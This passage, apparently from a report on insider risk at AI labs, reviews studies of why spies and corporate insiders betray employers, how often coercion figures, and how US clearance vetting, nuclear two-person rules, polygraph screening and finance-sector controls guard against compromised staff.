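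| Nvidia: Jensen and Alice Huang | No reported charge over the relationship; Nvidia's investigation continues | Unknown, and hardly necessary for so famous a target | No public allegation, though a hidden affair could have supplied leverage | He denies sharing confidential information, and the board's early view was that no secrets were compromised |
| Google: Linwei Ding | Convicted in January 2026 | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes, more than 2,000 pages |
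| Twitter: Ahmad Abouammo and others | Jury convicted Abouammo; three men charged in all | No sign of it in the choice of employees | No; Saudi Arabia paid him | Yes, private data about users |
| Google: engineer approached in New York | Reported to Google's security team; no reported charge | Unknown; the woman named a town near his hometown | No | No reported loss |

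## How often insiders are coerced: studies of known cases

Five recent cases are too few to estimate how often insiders act under threat. Coercion is rare in the much larger sets of known cases that researchers have collected. The most detailed set covers 209 Americans who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2015. Coercion was the only or main motive for five of them, all of whom began before 1980, and it played a smaller part for another six.

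### Americans who spied

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Defense Department set up after a run of spy scandals in 1985, maintains the database. Herbig analyzed it in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017). Most of the 209 went to prison. The others include people against whom the evidence was clear but who defected, died or received immunity before a trial. Coders worked mainly from news reports, biographies and other public material. They recorded every motive they could find and, where someone had several, judged which mattered most. Herbig calls that judgment subjective.

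The table adds up her counts. People can have several motives, so the last two columns come to more than 100 percent.

| Motive | Only or main motive, all 209 | Played any part, all 209 | Played any part, the 67 who began in 1990 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 102 (49%) | 136 (65%) | 37 (55%) |
| Divided loyalties: putting another country or cause first | 52 (25%) | 65 (31%) | 30 (45%) |
| Disgruntlement, usually over work | 27 (13%) | 59 (28%) | 20 (30%) |
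| Ingratiation: wanting to please a lover, relative, friend or handler | 19 (9%) | 40 (19%) | 22 (33%) |
| Recognition or ego | 2 (1%) | 27 (13%) | 18 (27%) |
| Thrills | 2 (1%) | 25 (12%) | 5 (7%) |
| Coercion | 5 (2%) | 11 (5%) | 2 (3%) |

These percentages are shares of all spies, most of whom volunteered and so did not need to be threatened, at least at the beginning. Of the 207 whose route into spying is known, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited, 57 by foreign intelligence services and 30 by friends or relatives. If all 11 people whose cases involved any element of coercion were recruits, coercion played a part in about 13 percent of recruitments. For a lab employee whom a spy has already approached, that figure is a better guide than 5 percent, though it is probably on the high side.

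In one of the cases, a recruiter exploited a weakness without making a threat. Gregg Bergersen was a Pentagon weapons analyst who gambled. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman collecting information for a contact in China, took him to Las Vegas, paid for his gambling and suggested he might become a partner in a consulting firm. Kuo let him believe that the information was going to Taiwan. A hidden FBI camera recorded Bergersen worrying that he would go to jail if anyone learned he had shared a classified report, and Kuo promising only to take notes. Kuo had ample material for blackmail by then, but reassuring Bergersen worked. A CIA study that Herbig quotes describes this as normal practice, since a good handler tries to "stabilize and reassure the spy".

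Personal trouble appears far more often than coercion. Herbig's sources described 68 of the 209 people (33 percent) as struggling with debt around the time they began their espionage. Twenty had marital problems, 20 had recently started an affair, and 19 had separated or divorced. The final trigger seems to have been an immediate financial crisis for 16 people and a conflict at work or with someone they knew for another 16. A threat to the person or their family was the trigger for two. These are minimum figures, because reporters and courts often don't record such details.

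Herbig's data also lack a comparison group. Many honest officials have debts and bad marriages, and she does not estimate how many. In a hypothetical lab with 3,000 employees, 300 have serious debts and three will one day betray it. If a third of betrayers are in debt, as in her data, watching the 300 would catch one of the three and put 299 innocent people under suspicion.

### Insiders at companies

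The spies Herbig studied mostly passed government secrets, although 44 percent of those who began after 1990 held no current security clearance. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division has built the largest collection of insider cases from private employers since 2001. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) report that it contains more than 3,000 incidents and is based on cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable.

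The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers roughly 1,100 of these insiders, in cases of fraud, sabotage, misuse of systems and theft of intellectual property, but not espionage. Outsiders had "recruited or induced" 157 of them, or 14 percent. The count does not separate bribes from threats, so outsiders could have coerced anywhere from none of the 157 to all of them. Bribes seem much more likely, given how much of the set is ordinary fraud.

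Only 51 insiders (4.6 percent) showed signs of being disgruntled, and two thirds of those committed sabotage. An early CERT study of 49 attacks between 1996 and 2002 found that revenge played a much larger role. Commenting on that study in *Insider Threats*, security expert Schneier (2005) pointed out that it mostly covered destructive attacks on computer systems, for which revenge is the natural motive. How common a motive appears depends heavily on which crimes researchers collect, and nobody has collected thefts of model weights.

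The closest match is probably a set of 29 thefts that Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013) selected from more than 700 CERT cases in *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Inside the United States*. In each, an insider used a computer to steal a US organization's know-how for a beneficiary abroad. More than 70 percent of the thieves were scientists or engineers, and in 22 cases the beneficiary was in the thief's country of birth. The insider made the first contact in 11 cases and the foreign organization did in six, while in the other 12 it is unclear who did.

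Nearly all of these insiders wanted to help a competitor or start their own business, as did Linwei Ding at Google. In one case, a manufacturer's senior research engineer gave a lecture in his country of birth and was offered consulting work. Over more than five years, the foreign company paid him over $150,000 for trade secrets, sending the money to his relatives abroad to hide it. However, Collins and colleagues worked from public records, which might miss coercion, because an engineer whose relatives were in danger might prefer a court to think he did it for the money.

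Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure published a study of insider cases in 2013. Its successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), uses the study in *Personnel Security* to warn employers about people who join without malicious intent but whose loyalties later change. Martin and Mercer describe the same pattern, which coercion, debt, grievance or a better offer could explain equally well.

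### How far to trust a low figure

All these collections leave out insiders whom nobody caught. If people acting under threat hide better than people acting for money, or if their employers deal with them quietly, coercion is more common than the collections suggest. The undercount would have to be large to change the overall finding. If coerced spies were only a third as likely as others to end up in Herbig's database, coercion would play a part in 14 percent of all cases instead of 5. For the share to reach 36 percent, they would have to be only a tenth as likely.

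Coercion may be overrepresented or underrepresented among known cases, and it is hard to say which. Someone acting under threat may be too frightened to speak, but may also be the most likely to confess, because they never wanted to do it.

Much of the evidence on motives comes from the spies themselves after their arrest, and Herbig warns that they tend to view their own past favorably. In some of her 11 coercion cases, the spy may have blamed a blackmailer as an excuse. Other cases may be missing because the spy was still protecting someone. None of the 67 spies who began after 1990 had coercion as a main motive, but with so few people, the true share could be as high as about 4 percent, even if they were a random sample of all spies.

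Herbig attributes the decline of coercion to two changes. The fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989 ended Soviet control over relatives trapped in Eastern Europe, and growing acceptance of gay people weakened threats to expose them. Both explanations are plausible, but coercion had already vanished as a main motive among the 74 people who began spying in the 1980s, and the Wall stood for almost all of that decade. Another likely reason is that the 1980s brought a wave of young servicemen who offered to sell secrets. Recruitment by foreign intelligence services also fell, from 26 people in the first group to 15 in the second.

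The loss of leverage over families in Eastern Europe does little to protect an engineer with parents in China or Russia. Among the 67 most recent spies, 31 had foreign relatives and two had any recorded element of coercion, so having relatives abroad did not usually lead to a threat. But Herbig's data does not show how many of those relatives lived where the government that received the secrets could threaten them.

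The biggest gap is that the database stops in 2015, the year OPM discovered the theft of its clearance files, so almost every decision in it predates mass data theft. A recruiter in 1975 had to get to know people to learn about their debts and affairs, some of which can now be found by searching data. Fox, a researcher affiliated with the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, looked through commercially sold data for variables that could stand in for known insider-risk factors. An adversary could run the same search to find people to threaten or people who would welcome money, and the historical record suggests that offering money would work better.

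### The belief that a hidden private life invites blackmail

For decades the US government treated gay employees as security risks, on the theory that foreign spies could coerce them by threatening to expose a secret that would ruin them. President Eisenhower's 1953 order on the loyalty of federal employees listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for concern, and agencies dismissed or turned away thousands of people. Richard Gayer, a lawyer who handled clearance appeals, said in Spector's *Security Clearance Delays Hamper Gays' Careers* that before 1975 no gay person could hold a clearance at any level. *Military Policies Regarding Homosexual Behavior*, an article in the *Journal of Homosexuality*, reports that the armed forces discharged people for homosexuality partly on national security grounds.

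Officials sometimes applied the blackmail theory even where there was no secret. In one case from before 1975, a clearance examiner judged a man open to coercion although he had already said publicly that he was gay. The examiner cited the man's denial of one particular allegation and claimed that homosexuals as a class were open to blackmail.

Some real cases supported the theory. A paper by the CIA's security office cites John Vassall, a British embassy clerk whom the KGB recruited in Moscow in the 1950s through what it calls homosexual compromise. It also cites Raymond DeChamplain, a US Air Force sergeant arrested in Bangkok in 1971 as he was about to hand four Top Secret documents to a KGB officer. After his arrest, when he had a strong reason to present himself as a victim, DeChamplain said that the Soviets had threatened to expose him, along with "other pressures and inducements".

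Even if both men told the whole truth, their cases only weakly support a ban. Sex between men was a crime in Britain until 1967, and exposure would have ended either man's career, so their own governments had created much of the penalty that made the KGB's threat frightening. Also, two cases cannot show that gay employees were easier to blackmail than, for example, married employees having affairs.

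In 1987 the Defense Department asked PERSEREC to re-examine its rules on sexual conduct. *Homosexuality and Personnel Security* (Sarbin, 1991) separated two questions that officials had usually merged: whether gay people are security risks simply because they are gay, and whether someone who hides being gay is open to blackmail. On the second question, Sarbin, a retired psychology professor, had already told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that "having a personal secret is what makes one vulnerable," and that this was true of any secret, whoever held it.

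According to an abstract held by NCJRS, the Justice Department's research library, one report found that being gay does not make a person unreliable or disloyal. Hiding it may expose someone to threats, but not necessarily more than hiding adultery does. *Security Clearances* (1995), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, found no clear link between sexual orientation and espionage.

Herbig's later figures weakly support the same conclusion. Seven of the 173 spies whose sexual orientation PERSEREC recorded were gay. That number doesn't support the idea that gay people were the obvious targets for blackmail, but it also can't prove they were a lower risk, because the ban kept many of them out of sensitive jobs and gave others a reason to hide their orientation.

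Policy changed unevenly. *Gays in the Foreign Service* (1992), from the diplomats' professional association, AFSA, reports that the National Security Agency began in 1988 to give gay people access to some of its most sensitive material under certain circumstances. At about the same time, the CIA stopped treating homosexuality as a sufficient reason for refusal. In early 1995, GAO found that the Defense Department and the Secret Service still had procedures that let investigators ask about sexual orientation, though both said it was no longer a criterion. That August, President Clinton ordered agencies not to infer anything about a person's eligibility from sexual orientation alone. The military continued to discharge openly gay troops until 2011.

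Agencies remained concerned about concealment. Every agency in GAO's review said that hiding any behavior someone could use for blackmail was a security matter. That rule is much better than the ban because employees can change whether they hide something.

### What disclosure removes, and what it leaves

An employee who has told her employer about a debt or an affair and kept her job has little to fear from a threat to tell her boss. Modern clearance rules are partly based on this reasoning, and a lab could apply it without a clearance system.

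The argument depends on how the employer responds to disclosure. A gay official in 1960 could have removed the KGB's leverage by telling his security office, but the office would then have dismissed him, which was the harm the blackmailer was threatening. An engineer who suspects she will lose access to the best projects if she admits a gambling problem faces a milder form of the same choice, and a promise in the staff handbook may not reassure her.

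An employer's tolerance does not protect staff from threats to reveal a secret to someone else. A researcher from a country that punishes gay sex may be open about his partner in San Francisco while his parents know nothing, and a coercer could threaten to tell them or the police in their town. Someone who has already sold a stranger a confidential document would have to confess to a firing offense and perhaps a crime, so a lab can reduce this leverage only by making an early confession clearly better for the employee than a late one.

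Disclosure doesn't protect against threats that involve no secret. If the threat is a police visit to the parents of Dana, the hypothetical engineer, nothing she could reveal in advance would remove it.

Disclosing a secret also creates a record of it, which thieves can copy as they copied the SF-86s. An affair that only two people know about is hard for thieves to discover, but once disclosed it may be in a security officer's notes, an email to human resources and a cloud backup.

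A lab that invites disclosure could reduce the danger by recording very little, for instance only that an employee raised a personal matter and that security staff resolved it. But a later investigator would then have less information.

### The critical-pathway model

Most people with debts, secrets or grievances never harm their employers. The psychologist Eric Shaw developed the critical-pathway model to explain why a few do. In this model, harm comes at the end of a sequence:

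1. The person has a predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules, a psychiatric disorder, poor social skills or risky contacts.
2. Stress builds up. It may be personal or professional, and Shaw includes welcome events such as a promotion or a marriage, because they also demand adjustment.
3. The person starts to behave in ways that worry colleagues, for example by breaking workplace rules.
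4. The organization responds badly. It may ignore the behavior, or punish it in a way that deepens the grievance.

Someone can leave the path at any stage, and Shaw's method also looks for circumstances that lower the risk. *The Psychology of Insider Risk*, a later book on the model, treats the predispositions in detail. British security officials also draw on the model. NPSA's *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk* lists a 2015 paper by Shaw and Laura Sellers among its sources on David Smith, a guard at the British embassy in Berlin who spied for Russia. The NPSA publication advises employers to keep in regular contact with staff during periods of disruption.

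The evidence for the sequence comes from looking back at offenders. Herbig summarizes a 2006 comparison of spies and computer saboteurs by Band and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon. Most of the offenders had personal traits that added to their risk, and stressful events, including punishment at work, usually came before the harm. Colleagues could often have noticed worrying behavior, and many employers missed or ignored broken rules. But everyone in the comparison had committed an offense. Without a matching group of employees who had the same traits and similar stress but committed no offense, researchers cannot tell how much any step raises the risk.

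The traits themselves are common. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* describes a late-1990s study in which Shaw, Jerrold Post and Keven Ruby linked insider risk to features such as entitlement, frustration and a lack of empathy. Some of these could be found in most large engineering teams. Saddiqa et al. (2025) reviewed research on the psychology of insiders and concluded that the field still needs stronger theoretical foundations. Warning signs may also be less visible than the model implies. Herbig's sources reported a radical change in behavior before the spying began for only 16 of the 209, though this count is affected by the same missing data as the others.

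Coercion fits the early part of the model badly. An employee whose parents have just had a visit from the police may have no predisposition, a clean record and a job she loves. Her stress comes from the threat itself, which arrives from outside in a single day. A program that scores employees on personality and past conduct would probably rank her among the safest people in the company.

The last step fits her much better. She may become distracted, miss deadlines or ask odd questions about access, and her manager may respond with a performance warning. Or she may go to the security team and be locked out of her account by the afternoon, with nobody willing to say when she can return. Her colleagues with families abroad would hear about it, and the next one to get such a visit would have a reason not to report it.

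## How defense and finance guard against compromised staff

The US government investigates people's backgrounds before giving them access to classified information. Banks also vet the people they hire, but they put more effort into making sure that no employee can move money alone and unseen. Requiring a colleague's approval helps guard against coercion, because someone who threatens one employee gains no hold over the other.

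### How the US government decides whom to clear

A trained official called an adjudicator decides on a clearance by comparing the applicant's SF-86 and the investigators' findings with the 13 guidelines in ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

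Under each guideline, the adjudicator looks first for facts that raise a concern and then for facts that reduce it. She also considers the applicant as a whole, including how serious and recent any misconduct was, whether it is likely to recur, and how easily someone could use it to pressure the applicant. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. The adjudicator can approve the clearance, approve it with a warning or special precautions, or refuse it.

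Three of the guidelines deal most directly with leverage:

- Foreign influence: relatives and friends abroad raise a concern if a foreign government could use them to manipulate or pressure the applicant. The adjudicator considers which country they live in, what they do there and how close the applicant is to them. Deep ties to the United States can outweigh the concern.
- Finances: unpaid debts, hidden gambling losses and unexplained wealth all count against an applicant. A debt counts for less if it came from something like illness or a business downturn and she is dealing with it responsibly.
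- Personal conduct: this covers lying during the process, and hiding behavior that would damage the person's standing if it came out. An applicant can help herself by correcting a false answer before anyone confronts her with it, or by taking steps to make the secret less useful to a blackmailer.

Dana, the hypothetical engineer with debts and parents abroad, once held a clearance, so an adjudicator must have judged her parents an acceptable risk. Her later debt might not have changed that if she was repaying it. But the adjudicator had to predict what she would do if her parents' government threatened them, and nothing on her form or in her neighbors' interviews could show that, because she had never faced such a threat.

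Clearance adjudication is meant to keep risky people away from secrets, but its effectiveness is hard to test. A study by the Defense Personnel Security Research Center rated the 1997 guidelines adequate overall, with the guideline on finances among the strongest and the one on foreign preference among the weakest. Such ratings cannot establish whether people denied clearances would have betrayed the government.

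The guidelines also depend on the facts in the file, which can be incomplete. The Navy gave Aaron Alexis a Secret clearance in 2008. His background investigation mentioned a 2004 arrest for deflating a car's tires but not that he had shot them. In September 2013, while working for a contractor, he killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard.

### What cleared people must report

Clearance holders must keep reporting to the government after they are cleared. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* requires them to get approval before private travel abroad and to report continuing contact with foreigners that involves affection, obligation or intimacy. People with access to Secret information must report arrests, bankruptcy, debts more than 120 days overdue, and treatment for drinking or drugs. Those with Top Secret access must also report marriage, live-in partners, foreign roommates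 and foreign bank accounts. Everyone must report attempted blackmail or coercion. The eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, part of the federal rules for contractors, applies these duties to companies and their cleared employees.

People must also report colleagues who, for example, have heavy debts or refuse to follow security rules. ODNI says these duties are spelled out because, after several espionage cases, colleagues said they had noticed odd behavior but had not known how to report it, or to whom.

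These duties mainly help detect problems, though an early report can also stop an approach from going further. Their weakness is that a person must report a threat to the organization that can take away her clearance. The adjudicative guidelines partly address this by giving credit for voluntary reports and for promptly reporting foreign contacts and threats, but under them the adjudicator should also consider suspending her access while the matter is open.

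Many people do not report problems they are required to disclose. In fiscal 2021, automated checks raised alerts about 14,000 contractor employees, 8,000 of whom had not disclosed the problem, according to ClearanceJobs Blog, a trade site. Most alerts concerned crime or money. If people conceal an arrest that is already in a court record, they may be even more likely to conceal a threat that nobody else knows about.

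According to *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, the Defense Department and industry recognized early that it would be difficult for more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities to report their foreign trips one by one. The document comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which also carries out most federal background investigations.

Reporting by colleagues failed in the case of Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard airman with a Top Secret clearance. He shared classified material with an online group of friends from 2022 until his arrest in 2023, though nobody had threatened him. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job and had not reported everything they knew.

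### Continuous vetting and where the reform stands

The Defense Department used to recheck its roughly 4 million clearance holders every five to ten years, according to Air Force Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021). Continuous vetting replaces those reviews with automated checks throughout a person's employment. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes software that searches criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. When the software raises an alert, staff decide whether it is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators then gather the facts, and an adjudicator decides what to do. The agency may help the person deal with the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

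Continuous vetting finds recorded problems sooner. Air Force Times described one case in which it turned up a warrant for attempted murder five and a half years before the employee's next review. DCSA (2021) told contractors that, for people with Secret clearances, it was detecting problems seven years and one month before the next review was due to begin. For people with Top Secret clearances, the figure was two years and seven months.

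None of this shows that continuous vetting catches spies. Teixeira began posting secrets after the Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders in it. A credit report does not reveal that someone is sharing files with friends, or that police in another country have visited their parents.

The government began the wider reform, called Trusted Workforce 2.0, in 2018 and planned to finish it in fiscal 2026. Czyz (2026) told Congress in *Personnel Vetting*, her testimony for the audit office GAO, that the target was now the end of fiscal 2028. A major cause of the delay is that the computer system meant to run the reform is late. The Defense Department originally expected to complete the system in 2019. It had spent $2.4 billion on the system and its predecessors by 2024, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

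The officials in charge of the reform publish their own assessment. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) rates progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late. As of mid-2026, the position was as follows:

- DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June, with a few exceptions. DCSA (2026) announced in May that contractors' cleared staff must instead submit an updated questionnaire every five years.
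- Everyone in a national security position is enrolled in continuous vetting, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025). Only 54 percent of people in less sensitive "public trust" jobs are, and the council expects to enroll the whole workforce by September 2028.
- The most sensitive clearances took 148 days on average in early 2026, down from 206 a year earlier but still about twice the council's target of 75. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

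A DCSA official says AI is cutting background checks "from months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The official described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human, so the phrase probably applies only to parts of the process. The council's averages for whole cases are still in months.

Faster detection has also produced more alerts than the system can comfortably handle. Czyz said that the number needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 by mid-2025. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported more than 500,000 in one quarter for the Department of Homeland Security alone, which presumably counts alerts differently. Reviewing one took an average of 13 days. The department rated 92 percent of them low-risk and 2 percent,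 or about 10,000, high-risk. A security manager at the contractor MANTECH complained that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs.

The government started building the reform's new computer system after thieves took OPM's files in 2015. The system will hold the same kind of information as those files, and the Performance Accountability Council plans to consolidate vetting records in a single repository. GAO has recommended improvements to the system's cybersecurity.

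### Insider-threat programs at defense contractors

Private companies that hold classified information must run insider-threat programs, which makes them a closer model for a lab than a government agency. The requirement is in section 117.7(d) of the contractor rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. According to DCSA's *Insider Threat*, the government introduced it in response to the Navy Yard shooting. A contractor must train its cleared staff, control its classified systems, be able to gather relevant information from across the company, and appoint a senior official to run the program.

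DCSA's *ISL 2016-02* (2016) requires contractors to combine information from their human resources, security, information technology and legal departments. This is useful because a manager may see that someone has stopped meeting deadlines while the IT department sees the same person downloading files at night, and neither observation may seem important alone. The letter also directs contractors to report information relevant to the 13 adjudicative guidelines, so what an employee tells human resources about her debts may reach the government.

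These programs mostly detect harm. There is public evidence about whether they exist, but not about whether they work. DCSA (2026) reminded contractors that it will assess their compliance and that they must review their own programs every year. Companies without classified contracts can use voluntary advice, such as the guide that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency updated in September (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*).

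Reality Winner, who worked for the National Security Agency through a contractor, got past these defenses in May 2017. She printed a classified report on Russian hacking and mailed it to a news website. When the website sought comment, the agency checked its logs and found that six people had printed the report. That helped the agency identify her quickly, but only after she had leaked it.

### Compartments, two-person rules and nuclear staff

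A Top Secret clearance does not let its holder read everything that is Top Secret. For particularly sensitive work, officials can set up a special access program under section 4.3 of Executive Order 13526. They decide who needs the information, brief those people individually and keep a list of them. This limits what someone who gives in to a threat can hand over, and it leaves fewer suspects after a leak.

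The case for compartments rests mostly on reasoning, because the government rarely publishes what a spy failed to get. Compartments are weakest against the people who run the computers. Edward Snowden, who gave journalists a large collection of National Security Agency files in 2013, was a systems administrator whose job let him reach material from many programs. US prosecutors have charged him, but no court has tried the case.

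After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency said it would require two people for some administrators' actions. It took the idea from nuclear weapons security, where Defense Department rules forbid anyone to be alone with a weapon or its critical parts. The second person must know the task well enough to notice if the first does something wrong. If one in 1,000 employees is compromised, about one in a million randomly chosen pairs will consist of two compromised employees. But real pairs aren't random, because a compromised employee will ask whichever colleague trusts her most, and that colleague may approve without looking.

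Having several teams check the same work doesn't help if they all skip the check. In August 2007, a crew at Minot Air Force Base mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles armed with nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours, because several teams had skipped inspections that would have shown the warheads were real. The teams were careless, but a coerced employee could have taken advantage of the skipped inspections.

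Under the military's Personnel Reliability Program (Defense Department Instruction 5210.42), a commander must also certify that each person who works with nuclear weapons is fit to do so, after checks on their health, record and behavior. The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program (10 CFR Part 712) includes yearly medical and psychological evaluations and random drug tests. In both programs, supervisors and colleagues continue to monitor participants, and managers can quickly take someone off sensitive duties.

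The most important feature in a coercion case would be fast, temporary removal. Someone distracted by a threat to her family could step back from the weapon for a week without anyone deciding she is disloyal. But she may not believe that the removal will be temporary or harmless to her career.

During the Cold War, military reliability programs removed several thousand people a year from nuclear duties, mostly for reasons such as drugs, drinking or poor discipline. No one can know how many of them would have done anything dangerous. In 2014, while investigating drug use among its officers, the Air Force discovered that dozens of missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base, all certified as reliable, had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating.

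### What a screening test does when spies are rare

Many agencies use the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence after a dispute over testing scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories. It estimated accuracy from 57 studies, almost all of them about a specific event such as a staged theft. It concluded that tests about specific events can tell lies from truth at rates well above chance, though far from perfectly, and that accuracy in screening employees is almost certainly lower.

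The committee then imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a test that would rate a random spy as more suspicious than a random innocent person 90 percent of the time, which is more accurate than the research supports. The examiner can choose how suspicious a result must be for someone to fail.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
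| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | about 1 in 20 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |

The strict test classifies more than 99.5 percent of the employees correctly, but it is useless for its purpose because it clears eight of the ten spies. The sensitive test catches most of the spies but puts 16 percent of the innocent staff under suspicion. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. As the National Research Council explains, the results also depend on the test's accuracy and on how rare spies are, and an employer can do little about either.

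The calculation for polygraphs applies equally to personality tests, scores based on debts and relatives abroad, and AI systems that read staff messages for signs of disloyalty. In a lab with 3,000 employees, three of them compromised, the sensitive test would catch two or three and flag about 480 innocent people. The lab could not dismiss or thoroughly investigate everyone flagged, and the group might include many of its best researchers.

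A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If the 1,606 people who failed took another equally good test, about 6 spies and 256 innocent people would fail again, and the chance that each was a spy would rise to about 1 in 41. But someone who failed the first polygraph because she was nervous will probably be nervous again. The National Research Council noted that doctors screen for rare diseases only when the test is much more accurate than the polygraph or a better follow-up test exists, and the polygraph has no such follow-up. It advised that a failed test should at most lead to further investigation, never to action against the employee.

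A lab does better by watching for acts that honest employees seldom have reason to commit, such as bulk copying of model weights, than by watching for personal trouble, which most people have at some point. Suppose an alarm for such copying goes off for one honest employee in 1,000 and for 80 percent of the compromised ones. In the same lab, it would flag two or three compromised people and three innocent ones, who could probably explain themselves in an afternoon. These rates are invented, and a careful thief might avoid setting off the alarm.

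The committee found some evidence that truthful people who belong to stigmatized groups, or who believe that others think them guilty, may respond as liars do. A researcher who knows that her employer worries about people from her country could therefore fail a test because she fears suspicion, even if no one has coerced her.

The committee thought polygraphs might deter some people and persuade others to confess, as long as employees believe they work, but warned that too much faith in them could lead officials to relax other precautions. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow. His purchase of a house for $540,000 in cash would have been a better clue than the tests.

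The Energy Department stopped using polygraphs to screen staff without a specific cause in October 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The clearance guidelines now forbid officials to act against someone solely because of an examiner's reading of a polygraph test. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff but exempts government agencies. According to Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002), Senate testimony before the ban estimated that wrongly failed tests harmed 400,000 workers a year.

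### Controls on finance staff

Finance regulators write their rules expecting that some employees will be tempted. The table lists the main controls, which come from American rules unless otherwise noted.

| Control | Rule behind it | What it requires | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting and hiring bars | SEC Rule 17f-2; section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act | Securities firms send most employees' fingerprints to the FBI; banks need consent to hire people convicted of crimes of dishonesty | Prevents |
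| Fitness tests | In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime | Regulators approve senior managers; firms certify other key staff every year as honest, competent and financially sound | Prevents |
| Disclosure of personal trading | SEC Rule 204A-1; FINRA Rule 3210 | Investment advisers' staff report their holdings and trades; brokers' staff need consent to open accounts at other firms | Detects, and deters |
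| Monitoring of communications | FINRA Rule 3110; SEC Rule 17a-4 | Firms keep business messages and review them for signs of misconduct | Detects |
| Information barriers | Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act; section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act | Firms keep confidential information about deals away from people who trade | Limits harm |
| Dual authorization | Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires sound controls in general terms; bank examiners' guidance is more specific | One person enters a large payment and another approves it | Prevents |
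| Mandatory continuous leave | FDIC guidance of 1995; Federal Reserve guidance of 1996 | Staff in sensitive positions stay away for two weeks in a row while someone else does their work | Detects |

The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, FINRA is the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, and the FDIC insures bank deposits. The guidance on leave is nonbinding advice from bank supervisors.

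The evidence for checking finance workers' records is better than the evidence for most clearance rules, because regulators keep public files on brokers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were roughly five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. A past offense is therefore useful for predicting another, but much less useful for predicting who could be coerced.

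Firms also have to do the checks properly. In 2017, FINRA fined J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm $1.25 million for late or inadequate background checks on about 8,600 employees. Four people with disqualifying convictions had worked there, one of them for ten years.

Fitness tests can fail when someone moves between regulators. In 1992, Nick Leeson's application for a trading license in London ran into trouble because he had not disclosed an unpaid court judgment. His employer, Barings, sent him to Singapore, where he left the judgment off the form again and got his license. His hidden losses bankrupted the bank in 1995. Leeson ran both the trading and the office that settled the trades, so he was in effect checking his own work. Separating the two jobs would probably have exposed him regardless of what he put on the form.

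Requiring staff to disclose their personal trades makes it harder for them to profit from a secret in their own names, and it gives investigators records to compare. It does little to stop them from trading through someone else's account. In 2005, a Goldman Sachs employee, Eugene Plotkin, and a former colleague traded on stolen information about a takeover of Reebok. One of the accounts they used belonged to the colleague's aunt, a retired seamstress in Croatia. The account attracted attention only because she had made about $2 million in two days.

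Message monitoring has a similar gap. Currency traders discussed rigging exchange rates on recorded chat systems for years before anyone acted, though the stored chats later gave regulators strong evidence. In September 2022, the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms whose staff had discussed business in texts and apps on their own phones instead of on recorded systems. A coercer would probably also contact a staff member on a personal phone, which an employer has little right to inspect.

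Information barriers are finance's version of compartments. A bank separates the people who advise on a merger from those who trade shares, and records the name of anyone it allows to cross the barrier. The effectiveness of these barriers is hard to measure because nobody can count the leaks they prevent. In January 2024, Morgan Stanley agreed to pay more than $249 million to settle charges that included failing to enforce its barriers, after employees had leaked information about clients' large share sales.

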